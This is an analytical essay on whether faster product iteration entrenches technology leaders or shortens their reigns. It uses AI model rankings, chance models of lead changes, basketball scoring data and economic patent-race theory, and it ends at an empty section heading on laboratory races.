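# Does Faster Iteration Entrench Technology Leaders or Replace Them More Often?

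## The claim and how leadership is measured

Technology companies improve their products in rounds. They design a new version, build and test it, release it, learn from the results and start again. One round takes many years for an airliner, while the larger AI companies release a new language model every few weeks or months. People have long disagreed about whether shorter rounds let the leader pull away until nobody can catch up or make every lead brief.

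### Two rival claims

The first claim rests on compounding. Each round builds on the last, so a developer who is ahead has more to build with, and more rounds per year mean that the advantage compounds more often. Kokotajlo (2019), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argued a strong version of this claim: a great power thirty years ahead of its rivals during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world, so if AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two more ways a lead can grow: wide use of a product yields data that improve it, and the income pays for hardware that rivals cannot match. In AI, a lead also directly increases a developer's speed when its current model helps to build the next one.

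The second claim starts from copying. Rivals learn from every release what is possible and often how to do it, so more releases per year give them more to work from. This spread of the leader's methods to followers, through publication, copying, staff moves or open code, is usually called diffusion. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, describes a repeating pattern among language models. One lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, rebuild it in their own models and catch up, and then a new advance restarts the pattern. Each round also gives every rival another chance at first place. A change of method, meaning a new technical approach that makes part of the leader's accumulated work less valuable, can put a company that was well behind into first place.

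Whitfill argued in a forum post that compounding could also help a follower overtake the leader. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a follower could then use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. This leapfrogging, in which a follower passes the leader without first drawing level, requires access to GPT-8. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could stop competitors from using a model it sells, but expects labs to keep their best models for internal use, which would make those models much harder for competitors to use.

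### Leaders, reigns and turnover

Iteration speed is the number of rounds of improvement a developer completes per year, and its inverse is the cycle time. The leader is the developer whose best product ranks first on a stated measure at a stated date. Both the measure and the date matter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), collects results for Kimi-K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi-K3 came first in a web-page design contest and third on a popular index of mostly practical tasks, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

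Leadership is also hard to date, because developers have their products before anyone else does. Anthropic's staff could use its Claude Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before launch, but a ranking of released products does not count that time. Such a ranking also omits models that are never released, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the leading labs do not always release their most capable ones.

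A reign is an unbroken period in which one developer holds first place. Turnover is how often first place passes to a different developer, so a newer product from the same developer does not count. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led back to back from September 2024, which makes two leads in Epoch AI's count of days at the top per model but one reign for OpenAI. Counting by country changes the result again. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, so first place moved among companies but stayed in the United States.

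Entrenchment means that the chance of a rival displacing the leader in a given product cycle falls over time. One long reign does not establish entrenchment, because a leader whose risk stays constant will sometimes last that long by luck.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

There are at least three ways to measure how far one model is behind another, and Kimi-K3 illustrates all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one number. On this index, scaling01 estimated Kimi-K3 at about 155.5 and Mythos Preview, the highest-scoring American model in that comparison, at 161.

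- The capability gap is the difference in measured performance at one date, here about 5.5 points.
- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The American frontier passed Kimi-K3's level between a model of early February and one of early March 2026, so the lag in mid-July was 4.4 to 5.3 months.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level with a leader who stopped. On the trend of Chinese models up to then, they would reach 161 in early March 2027, nearly eight months after Kimi-K3 appeared. (scaling01 counts from the launch of Mythos Preview instead, and so gets eleven.)

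The last two figures differ because the lag measures how quickly the leader covered the gap, while the catch-up time depends on how quickly the follower will. They agree only if the follower improves at the leader's earlier pace. Catch-up time is usually the more interesting number but always the less certain one, since it needs a forecast; the 90% band around that March date runs from late December to mid-June. Lags have problems too, because they depend on the index and on the rule for ties. On the index of practical tasks, Kimi-K3's lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four months in early 2026, but at six if the follower has to beat the older model's score outright rather than come within statistical error of it.

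Elo ratings measure the strength of chess and Go programs. The system fits a number to each player's results so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts the expected score, which is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the usual formula for that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, which matches the official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. A score of 64% over a hundred games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. Only differences within one pool of players are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. Converting a lead into time also requires knowing how fast programs improve. A 100-point lead is two years' work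 if programs gain 50 points a year, but six months' work if they gain 200.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "faster", which can describe three quite different situations.

In one of them, all developers speed up. Suppose the leader has 110 useful ideas, the follower has 100, and each round of work increases both totals by half. After four rounds they have about 557 and 506. The gap has grown from 10 ideas to 51, but the follower is still a little under a quarter of a round behind. That lag is almost three months with yearly rounds, and three weeks if both developers switch to quarterly rounds. The same race can therefore be cited as evidence that leads compound, because the gap in ideas widens, or that leads are brief, because the lag in months shrinks.

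In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that his own argument had mistaken a lead in ideas for a lead in clock time. (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.) He corrected it with an analogy of two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. This represents projects that each run entirely on their own discoveries. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a wind blowing on both cars, which represents discoveries that everyone can use, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth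 century.

The result is different if only the leader speeds up. Suppose two developers start level, and one completes two equal rounds a year while the other completes one. After two years, the leader has done four rounds and the follower two. The leader was at the follower's present level a year ago, so the lag is one year, but the follower needs two years to reach the leader's present level. Every measure of the lead grows, and the lag, the figure people usually publish, understates the follower's disadvantage. A lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to speed up its own research would be in the leader's position for as long as its rivals had nothing comparable.

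The remaining possibility is that research speeds up while copying does not. If copying an advance takes six months, a copier trails by half a round when rounds are yearly and by two rounds when they are quarterly, so the leader is further ahead even though the lag in months is the same. There are reasons to expect copying to take some minimum time. Epoch AI notes that a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and rivals with more computing power would gain further ground in that time. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review made a similar point about leaks and spying, which depend on people and may not speed up with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads in clock time.

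### Counting reigns in months and in cycles

Suppose a rival has a 25% chance of displacing the leader in each product cycle. The leader then keeps first place for an average of 1/0.25, or four, cycles, which is 48 months if cycles are yearly and 12 months if they are quarterly. Moving from yearly to quarterly cycles also lowers the leader's chance of staying in first place for a whole year from 75% to about 32%, because the leader faces the same risk four times as often.

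The two counts can even move in opposite directions:

| Cycle time | Chance of displacement per cycle | Mean reign in cycles | Mean reign in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 months | 0.125 | 8 | 24 |

Between the first row and the last, the average reign halves in months, while the leader becomes twice as hard to dislodge in any given cycle. Measured only in months, leadership would seem to have become less secure. A shorter reign in months is therefore evidence of weaker leadership only if the cycle time stayed the same. The same condition applies to Epoch AI's finding that the median AI model since GPT-4 has led for about seven weeks.

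### Technical leads, market leads and power

A developer has a technical lead when it ranks first on a benchmark, and a market lead when it has the most sales or users. The market is winner-take-all when one developer gets nearly all of them. Power over others is distinct from both kinds of lead. Sytsma distinguishes the quality of a country's AI from how widely its economy uses it and how much hardware the country has to run it, and the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so. Hardware alone can give one side an advantage when both have equally good models because, as scaling01 notes, large numbers of newer chips let their owner run more copies of a model, and run them faster.

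Building factories, signing customer contracts and raising armies do not become four times faster when model development does, so a leader with a twelve-month reign has less time to turn a technical lead into something lasting than one with a four-year reign. The length of a reign in months is therefore the better guide to what a leader can do with its technical lead, while the length in cycles is the better guide to how secure that lead is.

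For advanced AI, the answer affects whether to expect a single dominant developer or a multipolar outcome, in which several developers or states hold comparable systems. If speed entrenches leaders, it matters a great deal who is ahead when AI research accelerates. If it shortens leads, rules for AI will have to bind several capable parties at once. Governments' beliefs about this matter even before anyone knows the answer. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a race for permanent first place pushes Washington and Beijing to launch systems they know to be unsafe, because each fears the other will deploy first. That fear would be much less justified if first place lasted only a few months and brought little advantage. Still, short technical leads would not guarantee a balance of power. In a companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma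 warns that competition may remain uneven even if every country can build frontier models, because differences in use and hardware can also widen the gaps between countries.

The evidence on the two claims includes calculations of what luck alone would produce, economic models of races, and records of real contests among chess and Go programs, AI models, chip and disk-drive makers, software firms and whole industries. Biologists have studied arms races between species for much longer, and forecasters have tried to predict what happens to a lead once AI does the research.

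## What chance alone would produce

To judge whether a reign is long or short, we need to know how long first place would last if no competitor had an advantage. Economists argued for a generation about whether market leaders keep their position, but they had not settled on this baseline. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, pointed out that if the typical leader stays in place for twenty years, one school can read that as long and the other as short. He worked out what luck alone would produce and compared real industries with that. The same comparison works for developers racing to improve a product.

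### Two equal rivals

Suppose two equally good developers start level, and in each round a coin toss decides which of them gains a point on the other. The gap between them is then a random walk, meaning that each step is independent of all earlier ones, so being ahead does not help a developer in the next round.

Over N rounds, the two rivals tie about √(2N/π) − 1 times after the start. Half of those ties lead to a change of leader, because the old leader is as likely as the rival to win the next toss. The lead therefore changes about 3.5 times in 100 rounds and 7.5 times in 400. As SciPython's *The arcsine law* (2017) notes, the number of changes grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the time between ties gets longer.

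If 100 rounds take a year, quadrupling the pace roughly doubles the number of changes per year. A year of 100 rounds contains about 4.5 reigns, and a year of 400 contains about 8.5. The average reign therefore gets shorter in months, from 2.7 to 1.4, but longer in rounds, from 22 to 47, even though the coin is the same. The size of the steps makes no difference. If each of the 400 rounds brought only a quarter as much progress, first place would still change hands about 7.5 times, because the leader depends only on which side of zero the gap is on.

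Even in this race, the longer a developer has led, the less likely it is to lose the lead soon. A developer that has held first place for ten rounds has about a 7% chance of losing it in the next two. After a hundred rounds, the chance is about 1%, because a developer that has led for that long has usually built up a gap that takes many tosses to close. The chance of displacement per cycle, which is how entrenchment shows up in a record, can therefore fall even when rivals are equal. Such a fall is evidence that gains accumulate, but not that being ahead makes the next round easier to win.

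An even split of time in the lead is the least likely outcome for two equal rivals, although most people would expect it. In a long race, the probability that a given rival leads for less than a fraction x of the time is (2/π) arcsin √x. Paul Lévy proved this result, known as the arcsine law, for coin tosses. Erdös and Kac, in *On the Number of Positive Sums of Independent Random Variables*, extended it to independent steps of almost any kind, as long as they average zero and have equal variance. The formula gives a 41% chance that one rival leads for more than 90% of the time. The chance that each leads for 40% to 60% of the time is only 13%, about the same as the chance that one leads for more than 99% of the time.

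Short races behave the same way. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, give the example of a random walk over ten periods. The most likely result, with a probability of 35%, is that one side leads in all ten, while the probability that each side leads in five is 6%. They explain that the next step is zero on average, so a side that is ahead will most likely stay ahead. Late comebacks are therefore rare. *Arc Sine Laws*, a chapter of an online probability textbook from LibreTexts, shows that in half of all such races the rivals never draw level in the second half.

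### Basketball scores

Few technology races have enough recorded rounds to test these formulas, but sports do. In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) modeled the difference in score as a random walk and compared the predictions with 1.3 million scoring events from 40,747 games of basketball, ice hockey, and college and professional American football.

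The fit was closest in professional basketball, where an average game has about 94 scoring events. A plain random walk predicts about 8 ties after the start, and the games averaged 9.4. (Every tie counts as a lead change here, so the lead passed from one team to the other less often than that.) The rules explain part of the difference. A team that scores has to hand over the ball, and it scores next only 36% of the time. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about 10.2. The arcsine law also held for the time a team spent in front. In a November 2010 game, the Denver Nuggets led the Chicago Bulls 90% of the time and won 98–97.

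Basketball teams differ in ability, but Clauset and colleagues estimated that luck influenced the final score of a typical game about as much as ability did. Over 94 scores, the difference in ability was too small to make the record look very different from a contest between equals. They interpret this to mean that keen competition among skilled teams cancels most systematic advantages and leaves luck to decide much of the rest. In college football, where teams are often badly mismatched, small leads were considerably safer than the random walk predicts.

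In the same model, a leader who is L points ahead with time τ left keeps the lead with probability erf(L/√(4Dτ)), where D measures how fast the gap wanders and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. In basketball, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with just under eight minutes left, while a half-time lead must be 18 points to be equally safe. The formula never overstated the safety of a basketball lead by more than about six percentage points. In a race between developers, quadrupling the number of rounds per year while keeping the steps the same size would make D four times as large, so a lead would have to be twice as big to be equally safe over the same number of months.

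### Luck in company records

A company can have many good years without having anything its rivals lack, though people who study business tend to assume otherwise. Denrell (2004) made this case theoretically in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*. He assumed identical companies whose resources grow or shrink at random, and found that large and lasting differences between them were likely because random walks produce long leads. Profits also persisted substantially in a standard model of competing producers whose costs follow a random walk. Denrell added that people will probably still find long winning streaks persuasive, because they look so unlike what most of us imagine randomness to be.

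Somewhat more American companies stayed near the top in performance from 1965 to 2008 than chance alone would produce, according to *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012). The study measured performance by return on assets and by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. It modeled chance as a Markov chain on percentile ranks, in which a company's chances of moving up or down next year depend only on its rank this year. But this model also produced enough lucky streaks to fool many observers, so the authors recommend especially strict tests before anyone studies a company to learn why it succeeded.

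The number of companies that would repeatedly rank near the top by luck depends heavily on how much rank carries over from one year to the next. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, reports that 45 of 865 companies with at least eleven years of data had ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If every year were a fresh draw, only two or three of the 865 would manage that in eleven years. If instead a company in the top tenth had an even chance of still being there a year later, about 36 would manage it by luck. The even chance is only an illustration, and companies with longer records had more opportunities, but 45 is much less impressive than it first looks. Raynor's later summary, Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, covers more than 25,000 companies over 45 years and reports that fewer than 350 passed the study's test.

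Those studies concern profits, but Sutton looked directly at which firm was first, using the market shares of leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over about 23 years. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, so leaders seldom changed through takeovers. For one test, he took the 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level early enough to leave some later years to study, and he split those years in half. If the gap followed a random walk, the two firms would cross again during the second half in 9 of the 18 industries. They did so in only 5, a shortfall that chance would produce about 5% of the time.

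In another test he simulated the random walks, using each industry's own history of changes in market share. The simulations predicted that the second firm would overtake the leader in 14.7 industries within fifteen years. The actual number was 11, which is within the range expected from chance (9.4 to 18.9), although the results fell outside the range for two of the four starting dates he tried. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leadership lasts longer than the benchmark predicts in at least some industries. This is fairly modest evidence for entrenchment, and differences in ability could also explain it. As Sutton notes, two firms with equal shares at one date may not be equally able, and a better firm that pulls ahead will tend to stay ahead even if its lead gives it no further help.

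### A small steady edge

Suppose one developer is slightly better and gains an average of m on its rival each round, with a standard deviation of s due to luck. After n rounds, its average lead is mn, but the standard deviation of that lead is only s√n. The better developer is therefore ahead with probability Φ(m√n/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

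| Rounds completed | m = 0.05s | m = 0.1s | m = 0.2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

An edge of 0.1s would be very hard to notice in any one round, since the better developer would gain ground only 54% of the time. After four rounds, it is still not much more likely than its rival to be ahead, but after 400 it is almost certainly ahead. More rounds per year let the advantage show sooner. A developer with this edge needs about 164 rounds to have a 90% chance of being ahead, which takes 41 years at one round a quarter and a little over three years at one a week.

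Faster iteration favors the developer that improves faster, which may be the follower. Suppose that developer starts 5s behind, a gap it would take fifty rounds to close at its average rate of gain. Its chance of being ahead is 1% after four rounds, 50% after fifty and 86% after 200. Fifty rounds take over twelve years if they are quarterly, but just over four if they are monthly. Faster iteration should therefore reduce the number of years a leader stays ahead if its only advantage is an earlier start. If one developer keeps a steady edge, changes of leader also eventually stop. Clauset and colleagues derived this for unequal teams, finding that the expected number of ties levels off in a long contest because the stronger side gets too far ahead to be caught.

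All this assumes that each shorter round is a complete new attempt, with the same average gain and luck as before. Developers could also shorten the cycle by releasing the same work in smaller pieces. If they split each round into four independent parts, each part has a quarter of the average gain and half the luck. The ratio m/s halves while √n doubles, so the better developer is no more likely than before to be ahead at the end of the year. Recorded lead changes could still increase, because there would be more dates on which to compare the two.

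### Staggered releases

First place can also change hands often when the labs' relative abilities stay the same. Suppose five equally good labs each release a model every six months on average, in random order, and the newest model always ranks first because all the labs are improving. A new model then comes out every 1.2 months on average. One in five comes from the lab already in first place, so the lead changes with only four in five releases, and a lab stays first for an average of 1.2/0.8, or 1.5 months.

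If all five labs halve their cycle from six months to three, the average reign falls from 1.5 months to 0.75. Each lab still leads for a fifth of the time, and a reign still lasts a quarter of a cycle. In general, with k labs and a cycle of c months, the average reign is c/(k − 1) months, so new labs shorten reigns too. Nine labs on a six-month cycle would also average 0.75 months. Real release calendars are less regular, and many releases do not take first place. If only half of releases did, the average for five labs on a six-month cycle would be three months instead of 1.5.

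Long reigns also occur in this model. If release dates are random, a given reign lasts more than six months about 2% of the time. But four years would contain about 32 reigns, so the chance that at least one lasts more than six months is about 45%. An observer who picked out the longest reign and then looked for its cause would be making the mistake that Henderson and colleagues found in studies of successful companies.

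### Investment and copying

In each of these models the odds are fixed in advance. Real companies decide how much to invest, and this may depend on how far ahead or behind they are. Sutton deliberately left such strategy out of his benchmark. In theory, a leader may respond to a narrowing gap by working harder, but in some models it does best to stop investing, even though this makes it easier to overtake. The leader's choice depends partly on what each company believes its rivals will do, which outsiders can rarely measure. In Sutton's data, industries that looked much alike had very different patterns of leadership.

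A coin-toss race also has no compounding. Denrell, Fang and Liu describe a chance process with compounding, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with an extra ball of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next, and the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each draw adds two balls instead of one, lopsided results become the most likely, and the chance that one colour ends up with more than 90% of the urn rises from 20% to 41%. Early draws influence the final share most, and more draws per year would settle the outcome sooner.

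Something similar can happen in markets where companies compete for the same resources. Wibbens (2021), in *The role of competitive amplification in explaining sustained performance heterogeneity*, presents a model in which small differences in resources grow into large differences in performance. The effect is strongest when the resources are easy to scale up, lose value quickly and cost money that a company cannot recover. A company's long lead in such a market may come partly from luck, ability and compounding together. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, propose a statistical method for estimating how much ability a good record implies after accounting for compounding.

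Copying, by contrast, tends to narrow the gap, since a follower who is far behind has more to copy. The random walk has no such effect, so its typical gap keeps growing without limit. Basketball has a weak version of the effect, in that the losing team scores at a slightly higher rate, and more so the further behind it is. The speed of an advance may also affect how easily rivals can copy it. *Entering a Golden Age of Sustained Superiority* (Henderson and Graebner, 2020) argues that companies need speed and flexibility to discover new opportunities, but that many discoveries are easy to put into practice and so easy to imitate. If quick advances are also the easiest to copy, faster iteration would weaken leaders in a way that none of these chance models can represent.

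## Economic models of races between leaders and followers

In economic models of races, unlike the chance models, companies choose how much to spend on research and development (R&D). A company's lead tends to grow if being ahead makes it spend more than its challengers, and to shrink if being ahead makes it spend less. Economists have found good reasons to expect either outcome, and which one results often depends on small changes in the assumptions.

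### Old profits and new ones

Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year, and a better product would raise that to $14 million. A challenger that earns nothing today would make $8 million a year if it launched the better product first, and the monopolist's earnings would fall to $3 million.

If no challenger is near success, the incumbent (the company already in first place) gains only $4 million a year by innovating, because the new product replaces one that already earns $10 million. The challenger would gain $8 million. Economists call this difference in incentives the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this literature, credits the argument to Kenneth Arrow (1962).

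Now suppose a challenger is sure to launch the product if the incumbent does not. The incumbent would earn $14 million a year if it launched first and $3 million if it did not, so it would pay up to $11 million a year to be first. The challenger would pay at most $8 million. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, and economists usually call it the efficiency effect. It arises because competition lowers total profits. A monopolist with the new product earns $14 million, whereas two competitors earn $11 million between them.

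The incumbent gains 4 + 7p million dollars from innovating, where p is the probability that a challenger will innovate if the incumbent doesn't. This exceeds the challenger's $8 million once p passes 57%. The result differs for a drastic innovation, one so good that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge. If it earns $30 million for whoever gets it and leaves the loser with nothing, the incumbent gains 20 + 10p million dollars, which is never more than the challenger's $30 million.

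| Chance that a challenger would otherwise innovate | Modest innovation: incumbent's gain | Modest innovation: challenger's gain | Drastic innovation: incumbent's gain | Drastic innovation: challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8 | 25 | 30 |
| 100% | 11 | 8 | 30 | 30 |

Gilbert and Newbery's model corresponds to the bottom row, because it treats the race as an auction that the highest spender always wins. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum assumed instead that spending only improves the chance of success. The incumbent then has less reason to hurry, because it keeps its old profits until somebody succeeds, and it spends less than a challenger on drastic innovations. She later found the same result for a series of drastic innovations with many challengers. For modest innovations, the efficiency effect can still outweigh the incumbent's reason to wait. Gilbert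 notes that, under plausible assumptions, the incumbent can spend more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

Salant (1982), in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the auction result also requires a patent that can't be transferred after the race. If companies can trade patents, challengers that are more efficient at R&D always win the race. The incumbent doesn't need to outspend them, because it can protect its monopoly by buying the patent afterward.

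*Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) models an incumbent that commits to its R&D budget before its challengers do. When the number of challengers is fixed, the incumbent chooses a small budget, because its rivals then spend less too and its current patent stays valuable for longer. When entry is free, the incumbent spends more than any challenger. Companies keep entering until another entrant would make no profit, so if the incumbent spent less, more would enter and the next innovation would arrive just as soon. Spending less therefore no longer protects the old product, and the replacement effect disappears. Etro concluded that a lasting monopoly may be a sign of open competition, while constant changes of leader may be a sign of barriers to entry. If the incumbent can't commit first, the model gives the usual result that the incumbent does no R&D when entry is free.

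### Small leads that end the race

A race for a single patent can end long before anyone makes the discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two companies whose chance of discovery rises with experience. One starts slightly earlier than the other. Either company would make a profit working alone, but if both continued until the discovery, both would expect to lose money.

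Since both companies gain experience at the same rate, the early starter is the first to reach the point where continuing pays even against an active rival. From then on it will not quit, so the other company must. The later starter can foresee this and has no reason to spend money in the meantime, so it drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and almost as likely to make the discovery first. This outcome is usually called preemption. Gilbert compares a leader in such races to the front boat in a sailing race, which need not increase its lead as long as it can stop the others from passing.

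Followers can compete again if they are able to leapfrog the leader. In a two-stage race, a follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, and the leader may then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that followers can compete if the leader learns of their progress only after a delay. In that version, each company can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower drops out if it is two steps behind, but sometimes tries to catch up if it is one step behind, because the leader may be taking a single step to save money.

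For example, if the patent is worth 20 and a double step costs 3, a leader one step from the finish takes the cheap option 30% of the time. If it did so more often, the follower would profit from attacking. If the patent is worth 40, this falls to 15%, because the follower has more to gain. A more valuable patent makes both companies work harder and leapfrogging more likely.

Faster monitoring helps the leader. If companies observe each other twice as often but research at the same pace, a follower competes only when it is within half a step of the leader. With instant monitoring, any lead ends the race. The outcome therefore depends on how much progress a follower can make before the leader notices, and shorter research cycles increase that amount unless monitoring speeds up as well.

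### Whether the gap widens

*Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on contests with random progress, divides the main results on patent races into preemption, in which the follower drops out, and increasing dominance, in which the follower stays in the race but tends to fall further behind. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a race with two stages. A company that has completed a stage has less work left before it can collect the prize, so further spending is worth more to it.

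This pattern depends on how past research helps. In Ulrich Doraszelski's 2003 model, as Gilbert describes it, a company's accumulated knowledge can produce discoveries even when the company spends little. A leader can then reduce its effort and rely on its stock of knowledge, while the follower works harder to catch up. The follower always spends more than the leader if extra knowledge brings diminishing returns, but if returns are increasing, it does so only once its own stock is large enough. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) also cites three empirical studies in which being behind made companies more inclined to innovate.

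Many markets have no finish line, and companies earn profits throughout. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found mainly that the gap in such a contest tends to move in whichever direction raises the two companies' combined payoff, after subtracting the cost of their efforts. This extends the efficiency effect. If a dominant company and a weak one earn more in total than two equals, the gap tends to widen. But expectations can also be self-fulfilling, and in some of their simulations this led the laggard to work harder than the leader even though every other effect favoured the leader.

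Philippe Aghion and several co-authors developed a model in which a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. Suppose companies that are level fight a price war and earn nothing, while a lead of one, two or three steps earns 10, 15 or 17. The first step adds 10, the second 5 and the third 2, so companies innovate hardest when they are level. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. A follower several steps behind has to pay for several rounds of research just to reach the price war, so it makes less effort, which is called the discouragement effect. As a result of both effects, innovation is slower when one company is far ahead.

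In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) showed that close races are not always the most intense. In his model, a company invests when it is far enough ahead to put its rival out of reach, or when it is behind and wants to keep its rival from doing so. A leader with a moderate advantage may have no urgent reason to invest, and an observer could easily mistake its slowdown for complacency.

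### Learning by selling

A leader can also gain from experience in production. A learning curve describes how a company's costs fall as it makes more units. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two companies that set prices for a series of buyers with different tastes. Each sale lowers the seller's future costs. The leader can afford a lower price, but the follower also has a reason to cut prices, because it needs the sale to learn.

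They found that dominance reinforces itself if companies care very little or very much about the future. Companies that ignore the future set prices according to today's costs, which favours the leader. Very patient companies consider the profits from many later sales, and the leader then has more to gain by staying ahead. Between these extremes, a lead may not reinforce itself.

The winner does not necessarily benefit from its dominance. Cabral and Riordan found that when dominance keeps increasing, the learning curve leaves the companies worse off than they would have been without it, although society gains. The companies compete so hard for early sales that they give up more than the later cost savings are worth. If the follower also has fixed costs that it can avoid by leaving the market, the leader may cut prices to drive it out. Economists have since estimated related models for Intel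 and AMD.

### Followers' costs and new methods

Most of these models assume that leaders and followers have the same research technology. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) instead assumes that a follower's costs rise with its distance from the leader, because patents block the obvious routes and knowledge takes time to learn. The paper uses the example of James Watt's steam engine, which several engineers improved on during the thirty years of his patent. None of them could sell an engine that used his separate condenser until the patent expired.

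In their model, a follower one step behind can still overtake, but a follower two steps behind gives up. The leader therefore has a strong reason to take one more step, and then it stops too. At any moment, a few industries have intense races and in many others nobody innovates, so the economy grows slowly. Some American data fit this description. Piazza and Zheng studied leaders of R&D-intensive industries between 1962 and 2018, and found that their R&D rose with market share until the share passed about 50%, then fell. It also fell after about ten years in the lead. These leaders may have cut R&D because they were safe from followers, as the model implies, but maturing technology could produce the same pattern.

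A follower that is far behind can catch up by changing its method. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) adds a radical approach that is less likely to succeed but costs the same however far behind a company is. Past a certain gap, the follower switches to it, and the leader can no longer discourage the follower by pulling further ahead. Andrews took the idea from research on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two IBM scientists in Zurich, were not experts in those, so they tried a class of minerals called perovskites and beat the record for the highest superconducting temperature by a wide margin. Cheaper radical methods also reduce effort in close races, because falling behind does less harm and a long lead is worth less.

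Whether a new method changes the leader also depends on when the incumbent adopts it. In *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008), an incumbent with a large market share may switch early even if it expects the new design to be slightly worse. A company that is well ahead wants to avoid surprises, and neither company can gain a huge advantage from a design they both use. An incumbent that is losing ground has less to protect and prefers to gamble on the old design. Changes of leader are more likely when a good new design performs badly at first, because the incumbent waits too long to adopt it. Once both companies have adopted the new design, catching up is harder if the design is very reliable. If every project succeeded, both companies would advance at the same pace and the gap would never close.

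### Contests that reset

In a tug-of-war contest, a player wins the prize by getting a set number of victories ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that each victory raises the winner's incentive to fight the next battle relative to the loser's. Once the lead is large enough, the trailing player practically gives up, even if the leader is still far from winning. This happens because a win in the first battle counts as much as a win in the hundredth.

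If early victories can become worthless, the laggard keeps trying. In one model, the contest has a fixed chance of returning to its starting point after every battle. In another, the iterated incumbency contest, there are many rounds, each with some chance that a change in technology or taste forces the incumbent to defend its position. The incumbent has a large advantage in that fight, such as needing only one win while the challenger needs several in a row. But the advantage does not grow from one round to the next, so with enough rounds the challenger will almost certainly take over at some point.

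If there is a 20% chance of a fight in each round and the challenger wins 10% of fights, the incumbent has a 2% chance of losing the lead in each round. The chance of at least one change of leader is 64% over 50 rounds and 98% over 200. The average reign is still 50 rounds, so frequent resets do not rule out long reigns. Deng and colleagues cite Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as leaders whose advantages lost much of their value when the technology changed. In their model, only the last incumbent receives the prize, so it leaves out earlier earnings, such as the large profits Nokia made before it lost its lead.

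### Laboratory races

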